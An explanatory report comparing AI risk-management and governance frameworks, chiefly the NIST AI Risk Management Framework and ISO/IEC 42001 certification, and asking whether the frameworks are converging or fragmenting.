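# AI risk-management and governance frameworks: how they differ, and whether they are converging or fragmenting

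## What the frameworks are and what convergence would mean

An AI governance framework is a set of expectations for how an organisation should manage the artificial intelligence (AI) it builds or uses. The term covers laws, technical standards, government guidance and companies' internal rules. Most frameworks address who is responsible for an AI system, what harm it could do, how staff should test it and what records they should keep. They differ in legal force, in detail and in what an organisation must produce to show it has complied.

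Many organisations face several frameworks at once. For example, a firm that sells software for screening job applications in Europe and the United States may have to comply with the European Union's AI Act, while some customers want a certificate under an international standard and others expect it to follow US government guidance. If the frameworks are converging, the firm should be able to do most of the compliance work once. If they are fragmenting, it will have to do the work several times or find that it cannot satisfy everyone. Which is happening depends a good deal on what convergence means.

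### Five kinds of instrument

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) sorts AI governance instruments into seven types by who writes them, how binding they are, and what they are for. Five kinds are enough for comparing frameworks.

| Kind | Example | Who writes it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| International principles | OECD AI Principles | Governments, through an international organisation | Political commitment, not law |
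| Binding law | EU AI Act | Legislatures | Mandatory |
| Certifiable standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | Standards bodies | Voluntary; an auditor can certify compliance |
| Voluntary guidance | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A government agency | Voluntary; no certificate |
| Company policy | Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | The company | Internal to the company |

The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a group of mostly wealthy democracies. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, write voluntary standards. Their ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and reviews it uses to run and improve an activity. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

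Schiff puts the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in one class because both guide how an organisation runs its processes. It makes sense to separate them when assessing convergence, because a firm can show a customer or regulator a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, but nobody issues one for the NIST framework. The kinds of framework also overlap. A legislature can make a voluntary standard mandatory in practice by referring to it in a statute.

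Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, a joint publication with Microsoft, arranges the instruments as a "stack" that runs from abstract declarations of values, through legislation, down to detailed industry standards. The legislation in the middle is binding, while the declarations above it are aspirational and the standards below it are mostly voluntary. A firm that wants to know exactly what to do therefore often has to consult a document that no legislature wrote. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stack grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025.

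These bodies write frameworks for different reasons. Legislators have little time and limited technical expertise, so they set goals and leave the details to others. Schiff cites an analysis which found that more than 99% of major US laws from 1947 to 2016 delegated meaningful responsibility to agencies. Governments also want a reputation for leadership, and some hope to export their legal values. Standards bodies and industry groups know that whoever sets the technical benchmark gains power over the direction of the technology. Companies write policies partly to head off stricter rules and partly because engineers can't work out what to build from a principle such as fairness alone. Microsoft, for example, describes building engineering and governance systems to put its published principles into practice.

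Schiff calls the result a "regulatory arms race". That seems fair for the bodies competing to write the definitive rulebook, but it does not explain all of the growth. Laws, standards and company policies do different jobs, so even a government with no rivals would probably want more than one of them.

### From principles to law

Ethics principles came first. According to *Draft:AI Governance*, an unfinished encyclopaedia article, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found 84 sets of ethical guidelines published by 2019, 88% of them after 2016. The guidelines converged on five principles (transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy) but differed significantly on what those principles mean and how to put them into practice.

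The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and they now have 47 adherents. The Principles set out five values: inclusive growth and sustainable development; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. They also include five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and international cooperation. *OECD updates AI principles* (2024), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, points out that the Principles are not law, though adhering countries make a political commitment to them. In June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD text. UNESCO has its own recommendation on AI ethics, which all 194 member states endorsed, according to the law firm Bradley's guide *Global AI Governance* (2025).

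The OECD's definition of an AI system may be its most useful contribution to convergence. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The OECD updated the wording in November 2023 and revised the Principles more broadly in May 2024. In the OECD's own comparison, the definitions in the EU AI Act, the NIST framework, the South-East Asian (ASEAN) guide and the Council of Europe's AI convention all match this one, refer to it or differ from it only slightly. The firm with the screening software can therefore expect much the same answer in most places about whether its product counts as AI.

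Principles alone did not specify how to run a test or whom to put in charge. Participants in the discussions behind *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, noted that almost every country and organisation now endorses some such principles, but that these stay aspirational without practical tools. Governments and standards bodies began to supply the operational detail in 2023. NIST released its framework that January, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024.

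### The risk-management cycle

These operational documents draw on risk management, a practice that banks, hospitals and energy companies used long before they worried about AI. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the current edition of ISO 31000, sets out a general version for organisations of any size or sector.

The screening firm would go through the cycle roughly as follows. It identifies what could go wrong, such as the software marking down applicants with gaps in their employment, most of whom are women. It analyses how likely this is and how much damage it would do, then evaluates the result against a limit set in advance. If the risk is too high, the firm treats it by withdrawing the product, retraining the software to remove the cause, having a person review each rejection to soften the consequences, sharing the risk with an insurer, or knowingly accepting what remains. After release,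 it monitors real outcomes and repeats the cycle with what it has learned. ISO 31000 is guidance on this process, and an organisation cannot obtain a certificate for it. ISO is preparing a third edition.

ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management, follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds material specific to AI, according to the OECD's catalogue of policy instruments. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* reduces ISO 31000, the NIST framework and the OECD's own guidance for businesses to four common steps: define the scope and context, assess the risks, treat them, and govern the whole process. In the NIST framework, the first three are called "map", "measure" and "manage". A wider comparison from 2023, the OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*, concluded that every framework in its sample follows a similar process, and that the processes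 are sometimes functionally equivalent.

This shared cycle is good evidence that the frameworks are related, but weaker evidence that they are interchangeable, because it is general enough to suit almost any organisation and the frameworks define risk differently. The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the harm in question is to public interests and fundamental rights. ISO 31000 and the NIST framework count good outcomes as well as bad ones, as the OECD notes in its glossary. ISO 31000 also ties risk to the organisation's own objectives. The OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises concern harm to people, society and the environment, including harm that a company is linked to only through its business partners. For the screening firm, the possible loss of a large customer is a risk under ISO 31000 but not, in itself, under the Act, so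 two teams could follow the same steps and identify different risks.

### Four levels of convergence

In political science, Knill (2005) defines policy convergence as an increase over time in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy across a set of jurisdictions. These characteristics might be the policy's objectives, its instruments or the settings of those instruments. On this definition, a table comparing two frameworks as they stand today can show only similarity. Showing convergence also requires an earlier comparison in which the frameworks were less alike. Frameworks can also converge in one respect while diverging in another.

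Knill was writing about public policies. An organisation that must comply with them also needs to know whether anyone will accept its compliance work, so it helps to separate four levels of convergence: shared aims, requirements, evidence and enforcement.

Frameworks share aims when their writers want the same things, such as safe systems and fair treatment. In AI this agreement came early, which is a little surprising. Knill reports a contested argument by the political scientist Peter Hall that policy ideas are harder to change than instruments and settings because they rest on deep beliefs, which would also make convergence on ideas harder. Early agreement on aims was probably possible because writers can endorse fairness in broad terms without committing to a particular view of what is fair.

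Shared requirements go further, since under both frameworks the organisation must do the same things. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Request for Information on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023), a White House consultation on cybersecurity rules, uses "harmonization" to mean a common baseline of this kind, which individual regulators could exceed. Frameworks that draw on the same sources can still impose different requirements. The consultation quotes a presidential advisory committee's observation that most cybersecurity regulations cite consensus standards but often diverge because regulators implement those standards differently. Requirements on the same subject can also differ in type. Schiff separates process-based standards, under which an organisation must follow a procedure, from outcome-based ones, under which the system must reach a target. For example, a duty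 to test for bias is process-based, while a limit on how much bias the test may find is outcome-based.

Two frameworks share evidence when one document or test result satisfies both. The main AI frameworks produce different kinds of evidence, which *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation and a conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold or used. ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a certificate and an audit trail. An organisation that follows the NIST framework documents its results and declares its own alignment with the framework.

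Authorities share enforcement when one relies on another's finding, so that the organisation answers for the same conduct only once. The Office of the National Cyber Director calls this "reciprocity", and its consultation raises the possibility of giving each company a primary regulator with authority over the common baseline.

Suppose the screening firm is covered by a voluntary guideline and a law that both aim to protect applicants from discrimination, and both require a bias test before each release. The firm runs the test, and its engineers write up the results in a ten-page memo. The memo satisfies the guideline, but the regulator that enforces the law accepts only a report from an independent laboratory, on a set form, about the exact version on sale. The firm therefore needs a second document, although the frameworks share an aim and, in this case, a requirement. If the firm had gone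 to the laboratory first, one report might have served for both.

Governments can share evidence without sharing requirements, so the levels need not be reached in order. They have done this in trade for decades. Under the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* with the United States, a European body can assess a product against American rules, and the American authorities accept the result. The *UK-USA Mutual Recognition Agreement* continues this arrangement between the UK and the United States for goods including telecommunications equipment. TACD's *TRADE 2001 Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a transatlantic coalition of consumer groups, distinguishes mutual recognition from harmonisation, which turns two standards into one, and from equivalence, which keeps both standards but treats them as the same because they produce similar results.

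### Overlap, conflict and fragmentation

Two frameworks overlap when they call for similar work, so that one piece of work might serve both. They conflict when meeting one makes it impossible, or significantly harder, to meet the other. The screening firm's two bias tests overlap. If one law required the firm to keep applicants' data for five years so that inspectors could repeat the test, and another required it to delete the same data after six months, the laws would conflict because the firm could not comply with both.

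Overlap can be useful. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication*, a guide from the US Congress's audit office, distinguishes overlap, where programmes have similar goals or activities, from duplication, where agencies provide the same services to the same people. Under the cybersecurity consultation's stricter test, a regulation is redundant only if regulators could drop it and still achieve its purpose. A laboratory's check on the screening software might well be necessary by that test, if it catches what the firm's own engineers miss.

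Having many documents does not make governance fragmented either. In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009) assume that all international governance is fragmented to some degree. They judge the degree by how closely the institutions are integrated, whether their core norms conflict, and whether the main actors support the same institutions, not by the number of agreements. They place the ozone-layer agreements, which comprise a convention, a protocol and a series of amendments, in their most integrated category because the convention and protocol govern every amendment. Their example of outright conflict, over plant genetic resources, involves only two agreements, one that reaffirms states' sovereign rights over biological resources and one that strengthens intellectual property rights.

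The OECD published its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI in February 2026, according to Freshfields. Each step in the guidance begins with a roadmap to the related provisions of existing frameworks. A company that already follows one of those frameworks can use the roadmap to see what it has covered, so the guidance may well make the field less fragmented even though it adds another document.

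Officials and experts at a Brookings dialogue in April 2026 also broadly agreed that the proliferation of instruments is not in itself the problem, according to Tanner and colleagues. One speaker distinguished real divergence from apparent divergence, in which governments move in the same direction at different speeds. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, go further and treat some duplication as useful, because parallel efforts work as natural experiments and a failure in one does not bring down the others.

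Schiff is more pessimistic and argues that organisations facing competing standards become overwhelmed, struggle to tell the good ones from the bad, and can slip into box-ticking. Some participants in the Brookings dialogue shared part of this worry, and thought that reconciling overlapping obligations is hardest for small organisations and public bodies. The remedy proposed there was to map frameworks onto one another, which would show firms that complying with one largely satisfies the others' requirements. It would not show whether a regulator or an auditor would accept the same documentation for each.

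## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, as Congress had directed in a 2020 law on AI research. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) offers guidance to any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, whatever its size or sector. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify organisations that follow it.

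More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed to the framework over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* resource page. NIST also held three workshops and took public comments on two drafts. Some of the wording is probably general because so many contributors had to agree on it.

NIST wrote the framework mainly for AI designers, engineers, testers, buyers and operators, and for their managers. It also names a second audience of researchers, advocacy groups, trade associations and affected communities, who are supposed to inform the first. For the job-screening software, the firm that builds it and the employers that use it belong to the main audience, while rejected applicants belong to the second. NIST expects the firm and the employers to share responsibility, but the framework does not list separate duties for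 each.

### The four functions

The central part of the framework, the Core, has four functions. NIST divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories | Example of a subcategory, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set up policies, roles and a culture for managing risk | 6 | 19 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk |
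| Map | Establish what a system is for and whom it could affect | 5 | 18 | The organisation documents how much risk it will tolerate |
| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | 4 | 22 | The organisation evaluates bias and documents the results |
| Manage | Decide which risks to treat, and how | 4 | 13 | Staff can deactivate a system that departs from its intended use |

The Govern function applies to the whole organisation. Under it, the screening firm would train its staff, plan for failures in a supplier's data or software, and decide how to retire old systems safely. The other three functions apply to a particular system. Under Map, the firm would record who will use the software, on which applicants and under which laws. It should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to build the product.

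Under Measure, the firm would choose metrics for its most significant risks first and write down any risk it cannot measure. People who did not build the software should take part in regular assessments. Under Manage, the firm would rank the risks by impact, likelihood and the resources available, then choose a treatment for each one. It should also consider whether an alternative without AI would work, and document the remaining risks to its customers and their applicants.

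NIST does not intend the Core as a checklist. Users may take the functions in any order and select only some of the subcategories, though NIST expects most to put the Govern outcomes in place first and then move on to Map.

Each subcategory describes an outcome the organisation should reach and leaves the method open. For example, the subcategory on bias calls for an evaluation and a record of the results, but doesn't specify a metric, sample size or pass mark. NIST calls this approach "outcome-focused", which can mislead because most of the outcomes concern the organisation, such as whether it has documented a test, rather than how the system treats people. By Schiff's distinction between following a procedure and reaching a target, most of the framework is process-based.

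### From a subcategory to the Playbook

An online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for every subcategory. One subcategory, Govern 1.6, reads in part, "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems", and the organisation is to fund those mechanisms according to its risk priorities.

On NIST's *Govern* page in the Playbook, the agency explains that an inventory is an organised database that may hold system documentation, links to source code, plans for responding to incidents and the names of people to contact. With a good inventory, the screening firm could quickly find out when it last updated a model, or how many people its models affect. NIST then suggests four actions, which are to establish policies that:

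- define how the organisation creates and maintains the inventory;
- make a specific person or team responsible for it;
- define which systems go in, preferably all of them and at least the high-risk ones;
- define what the inventory records about each system.

The actions are followed by questions for the organisation to answer in writing, such as how often it should check that a system is still accurate, and by a reading list that includes a US bank regulator's handbook on managing model risk.

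The Playbook's four actions are much more concrete than the subcategory, and they would help a firm that had never kept an inventory. But the firm decides which systems count as high-risk, and there is no set format or deadline. Each action also consists of establishing a policy, so the firm could complete all four without keeping its inventory up to date. NIST tells organisations to use as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they find useful.

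### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

The outcomes are supposed to make AI systems more trustworthy, and NIST breaks trustworthiness down into seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing it;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events;
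- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and can hold someone responsible for them;
- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system works and what its output means;
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by using less personal data;
- fair, with harmful bias managed: its developers and users address discrimination and other harmful bias.

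NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other six characteristics of trustworthy AI. The Measure function has one subcategory for each of the seven characteristics, plus one for environmental impact, which is not among them.

Improving one characteristic can weaken another. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which affects how fair its decisions are. The Playbook gives an example relevant to the screening firm: some methods for reducing bias rely on demographic information, which could conflict with laws against intentional discrimination. Measurement can show the firm how large such a trade-off is. NIST leaves the choice to the organisation and asks only that it be open about the decision and able to justify it.

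### Profiles

A profile adapts the Core to a particular setting. NIST describes use-case profiles for a single application, such as hiring, and cross-sectoral profiles for technologies or activities that many industries share. It also describes temporal profiles, which record how an organisation manages AI now or how it wants to manage it in the future. By comparing its current and target profiles, the screening firm could see which outcomes it has yet to reach and plan how to reach them.

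The Generative AI Profile, released on 26 July 2024, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST identifies 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions developers can take to manage them. The risks include easier cyberattacks and the production of disinformation and hate speech. The profile is more specific than the Core about what might go wrong, but the actions are still suggestions, and organisations choose among them according to their own goals and priorities.

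A profile for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. NIST's *Concept Note* of 7 April 2026 launched work on the profile but is not a draft of it. NIST wants the finished profile to help infrastructure operators choose risk-management practices and then tell developers and suppliers what they need from an AI system. It has invited operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and comment as the work proceeds. At the end of September 2026, NIST's *Super intelligence* topic page still listed the project as a concept note.

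### The revision and the politics around it

NIST always meant to update the framework and planned a formal review by 2028, but it began the revision early for political reasons. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A notice above NIST's online *Executive Summary*, still there in August 2026, reports this instruction and states that a revision is in progress. Version 1.0 therefore remains the current text, and the Playbook will not change until NIST finishes the revision.

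The instruction affects little of the 2023 text, which does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change". Misinformation is one of the risks in the Generative AI Profile, and the closest match to climate change is the subcategory on the environmental impact of training and running models. The title of the third Govern category does include diversity, equity and inclusion. One of its two subcategories recommends that diverse teams inform decisions about risk, and the other covers who oversees an AI system and in what role. If NIST deleted the whole category, it would have to move the material on human oversight elsewhere.

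The notice does not list fairness or harmful bias among the references to remove, so the framework's seventh characteristic, which covers both, could survive intact. If NIST weakened it, the framework would diverge in substance from the OECD Principles and others that include fairness among their aims. The new version number may indicate the extent of the changes, since NIST reserves a new first digit for major revisions and would call a minor one 1.1.

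On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST is updating its communications to match and has already renamed one of its AI programmes, though its topic page still used the framework's old name the day after the order. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The framework's definition of an AI system comes from the OECD and ISO. A new label alone would not change which products the framework covers, but it would inconvenience firms that have to keep one set of documents for American and European readers.

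### New work on agents

Version 1.0 has no guidance specific to AI agents, which can take actions on their own and have become common since 2023. Some of its outcomes still apply to them. For example, the Manage function includes being able to deactivate a system that isn't working as intended, which leaves an organisation better prepared for an agent that goes wrong.

NIST is dealing with agents mostly in projects separate from the framework. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, lists three strands of work in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026): industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to counter them,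 meant to give later standards a common vocabulary, with comments open until 18 December. The critical-infrastructure profile, which builds on the framework, is also supposed to give operators more confidence in deploying agents.

Another draft, the Cyber AI Profile, adds AI-specific priorities to NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework, as the law firm Crowell notes in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. A company that deploys agents may soon have to consult several NIST documents with different structures. Some fragmentation can therefore arise within a single agency, though NIST can keep its own documents consistent.

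Voluntary documents like these can also gain force later. Crowell thinks the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. Pillsbury, another law firm, advises financial institutions to comment on the agent work early, before the resulting standards influence procurement and supervision. The main framework has already gained some force, since several American state laws refer to it.

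### Adoption and the problem of thresholds

There is little public evidence on how many organisations use the framework. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* home page directs readers to examples of organisations that build on it, but gives no adoption figures. The examples do not show what share of organisations have adopted the framework, or how many of the 72 outcomes a typical user achieves. The number of contributors, 240, does not measure adoption either, because an organisation can comment on a draft and never use the final framework.

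Even a good adoption figure would be hard to interpret, because an organisation can claim to follow the framework after changing very little. NIST lets users choose among the subcategories, and nobody checks the result. Most importantly, NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its goals. The framework's safety subcategory comes close to a threshold, since the remaining risk must not exceed the tolerance, but the organisation usually sets that tolerance itself.

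The Playbook's approach to scoring shows how much this matters. It describes a typical calculation in which

risk ≈ impact × likelihood

and the organisation places the score on a scale of its own. Suppose two firms sell similar screening software, and both use scales from 1 to 5. Each rates the impact of wrongly rejecting qualified women at 4 and the likelihood at 3, which gives a score of 12. The first firm accepts nothing above 10, so it retrains its model. The second accepts anything up to 15 and releases the product unchanged. Both have followed the suggested method, and both can truthfully describe their work as aligned with the framework.

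NIST defends the framework's flexibility as deliberate. From the start it wanted a catalogue of outcomes that any sector could use, and a single limit could hardly suit both hiring software and a model that compresses video. There was also no consensus in 2023 on robust ways to measure AI risk, so a numerical limit would have implied more precision than the available methods could support. Where a law or a sector's rules already set a limit, NIST tells organisations to follow it. It also gives them one firm instruction, which is to stop developing and deploying any system that presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already occurring, until they can manage those risks.

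This is a good defence of the framework as a tool for an organisation that wants to manage its risks, but a poor reason for a customer or regulator to rely on a bare claim of alignment with it. NIST concedes that using the framework will not, on its own, give an organisation the right incentives or culture. It is also unclear how much the framework improves AI systems in practice. In 2023 NIST left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure gains in trustworthiness, to future work.

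An organisation can use the framework's tools to make its claim more informative. The screening firm could give customers its current and target profiles, a list of the subcategories it left out, and the level of bias at which it would withdraw the product. An employer could then compare that limit with its own. Comparing two suppliers would be harder, because NIST prescribes no template for profiles and each firm may report different things.

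## ISO/IEC 42001 and certification of AI management

A supplier can apply for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 to give customers more than its own word about how it manages AI. ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023 for organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI (ISO/IEC, 2023). Both a firm that sells job-screening software and an employer that uses it could therefore seek a certificate.

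ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. An auditor examines how the organisation governs its AI, including who is responsible for a system, how staff assess its risks and what they do when it fails. The auditor does not certify that any product is safe. The standard sets no thresholds for accuracy or bias, and it defines data quality as meeting the organisation's own requirements.

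### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow a plan-do-check-act cycle. The organisation plans how to manage its AI, carries out the plan, checks the results and acts on what it has learned.

Most of the clauses cover planning. Under Clause 4, the screening firm would establish its role, identify the laws that apply to it and decide which of its activities the management system will cover. It must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. The White House has told NIST to remove that subject from the NIST framework. Under Clause 5, the firm's top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers risk assessment, risk treatment, the software's impact on people, and the firm's objectives. Clause 7 covers the resources, skilled staff and records that the plan needs.

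The firm then carries out its assessments and treatments (Clause 8), monitors the results through internal audits and management reviews (Clause 9), and corrects any problems (Clause 10). Suppose it plans to test every release for bias and to hold back any release in which the rejection rates of equally qualified men and women differ by more than three percentage points. The standard lets the firm choose this limit, so it could have chosen five points instead. An internal audit then finds that two releases went out untested while the responsible engineer was on leave. The firm has to deal with those releases and remove the cause, perhaps by appointing a deputy.

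### The 38 controls

Annex A groups 38 controls, which are specific measures for treating risks, under nine objectives. Annex B gives 25 pages of guidance on implementing the controls.

| Subject of the objective | Controls | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for AI | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources for AI systems | 5 | Document the data and tools that a system uses |
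| Assessing impacts | 4 | Assess a system's effects on individuals and groups |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Define how to test a system |
| Data for AI systems | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep the use of a system within its intended purpose |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Check that suppliers fit the organisation's approach to responsible AI |

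An organisation selects from the 38 controls those it needs for the risks it has found, then justifies what it has included and left out in a document called the statement of applicability. An employer that only uses the screening software might leave out the controls on designing AI systems, because it designs none. The firm that builds the software would need them, and it could add a control of its own, such as a quarterly check of rejection rates. This is stricter than the NIST framework, whose users can skip a subcategory without giving a reason.

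### Impact assessment

A firm can assess its risks thoroughly and still think mainly about its own losses, so ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an AI system impact assessment, a formal process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. For the screening software, the firm would work out which applicants the model might wrongly reject, whether some groups would suffer more than others, and what to change.

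A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on when to carry out these assessments and what to record. It brings ISO/IEC 42001 somewhat closer to the EU AI Act's definition of risk, although the firm still decides how much impact is acceptable.

### How a firm gets a certificate

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A firm that wants certification applies to a certification body, such as BSI in the UK, whose auditors follow common international rules. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces those rules in detail in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

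The firm first proposes the scope of the certificate, which is the set of systems, sites and activities it will cover. The firm must also disclose any consultants who helped it build the management system. The certification body cannot help build the system, because the rules forbid it to advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.

In stage 1 of the audit, the auditors study the firm's documents, including its AI policy and risk assessment, to understand the design of the system and judge whether the firm is ready for stage 2. They write a report that helps them plan stage 2, when they interview staff, observe work and read records to check whether the firm does what its documents describe. At the screening firm, they might pick five releases and ask for the bias test behind each one. If the firm wants to withhold source code or raw data as confidential,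 the certification body can proceed only if it decides that it can still do an adequate audit.

Auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. The firm must correct major nonconformities before it can be certified, but for minor ones it needs only an acceptable plan to correct them. People who did not carry out the audit make the final decision on certification.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate runs for three years, with surveillance audits in the first two and a recertification audit in the third. The certificate of Auditdata (2026), a Danish software company, lists 2 April 2026 as the last day of the on-site audit and 9 April as the decision date. The first surveillance audit must take place by 9 April 2027.

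A firm that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can save some of this work. ISO's management-system standards share clause numbers, headings and much of their wording, so the firm can extend its existing internal audits and management reviews to AI. The certification body may audit both systems together and accept combined documents if it can clearly identify the AI parts.

Even a well-conducted audit examines only a sample, and the auditors must warn the client that this introduces some uncertainty. It is also not a legal compliance audit, and a certificate does not establish conformity with the EU AI Act, which grants a presumption of conformity only for compliance with harmonised standards.

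### Who checks the auditors

National accreditation bodies assess whether certification bodies are competent and impartial, using the general standard ISO/IEC 17021-1. In 2025, the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, ran a pilot for AI management systems in which its assessors watched audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. Seven certification bodies were close to finishing the process that September, and 12 more were working on their applications.

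ISO (2025) added rules specific to AI in July 2025 with ISO/IEC 42006. Every auditor must have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, at least a year's experience with AI systems, 24 hours of training, and recent experience of auditing management systems. During a transition period that runs to 2027, lead auditors may count three information-security audits in place of three AI ones. This allowance was probably unavoidable for such a new standard, but it means some lead auditors will know security much better than AI.

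Certification began before these rules existed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Conformity Assessment Sub-Working Group: 2025 Activity Report* (2026) reports that accreditation bodies in the United States, South Korea, India, the Netherlands and Singapore also started early. Those first audits may well have varied in depth.

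Accreditation bodies have agreements to treat one another's work as equivalent, so that a certificate from one country counts in another. Japan AISI reports that in April 2026 these agreements did not yet cover ISO/IEC 42001. The Asia-Pacific group had agreed in July 2024 to add the standard once ISO/IEC 42006 was published, and a newly formed global body was still considering it. In the meantime, BSI obtained separate accreditations from the British, Dutch and American bodies (BSI, 2026). Certifiers have therefore had to go through similar assessments more than once, even though there is a single international standard.

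### What a narrow scope leaves out

Suppose the screening firm sells two AI products, software that ranks and rejects applicants and a chatbot that arranges interviews. It includes only the chatbot in the scope of its certification, passes the audit and advertises its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is genuine, but the auditors never examined how the firm manages the ranking software.

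ISO/IEC 42006 limits this tactic by requiring the scope to include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so the firm could not certify the chatbot while leaving out how it handles the chatbot's data. The firm also may not suggest that the certificate covers anything outside its scope. But the firm can still choose which systems to submit for certification, and a hurried buyer could easily assume the certificate covers the whole company.

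Certificates vary a good deal in what they cover. The one that AWS announced in 2024 covered four named services, so it offered no assurance about the company's other AI services. Integral Ad Science, an advertising-technology company, extended its existing certificate to cover its attention-measurement and ad-fraud products, according to MediaNews4U's *IAS earns annual ISO 42001:2023 recertification for AI management* (2026). Auditdata's certificate covers the company's use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes, but names no AI product. It also carries a notice, which ISO/IEC 42006 requires, that it does not authorise product labelling.

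A buyer can find the scope on the certificate or ask the certification body for it. The statement of applicability is harder to obtain, because the certificate cites only its version and the certification body must keep its contents confidential unless the client agrees to release them. An employer that wants to know which controls the screening firm left out has to ask the firm.

### Numbers and demand

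Certificates are still rare, though nobody seems to have a reliable count. ISO's survey for 2024 covered 16 management-system standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, according to Global STD (2025). The available estimates come from companies with a commercial interest. ISMS.online, a compliance vendor, estimated that fewer than 500 organisations were certified in early 2026, while the training company NovelVista cites an estimate of about 350 by the middle of the year. By comparison, the 2024 survey recorded 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001.

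If ISO adds the AI standard to its survey, the first few years of figures will need careful reading. The consultancy Mesopartner notes that important certification bodies have taken part in some years but not others, which makes it hard to compare totals over time. One certificate can also cover many sites, so the number of certificates does not measure how much activity auditors have examined.

Buyers still have good reasons to ask for a certificate. An employer choosing between screening products cannot inspect every supplier's internal records, whereas one audit can serve all of a supplier's customers. Certificates are also easy to check. IAF (2025), then the international association of accreditation bodies, described a database of accredited certificates that companies can connect to their procurement software. Customer requests matter for standards in general. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes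 full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* lists supplier requirements among the reasons 861 respondents gave for using standards, although quality and safety came first.

None of these figures shows that certification changes how firms manage AI. The survey covered why organisations use standards in general, not ISO/IEC 42001 in particular. AWS reports that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings, but it may have had sound processes before it applied. A convincing study would follow firms from before certification and compare them with similar firms that never applied. It could measure, for instance, how often firms in each group released models without testing them.

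### Does certification reward paperwork?

Stage 2 of the audit checks, among other things, whether a firm follows its own policies, so a firm with lenient policies and tidy records may have an easier audit than a stricter competitor. For example, two screening firms could give the same risk the same score, set different limits on what they will accept, and both obtain a certificate. The stricter firm is more likely to receive a nonconformity because its limit is harder to meet.

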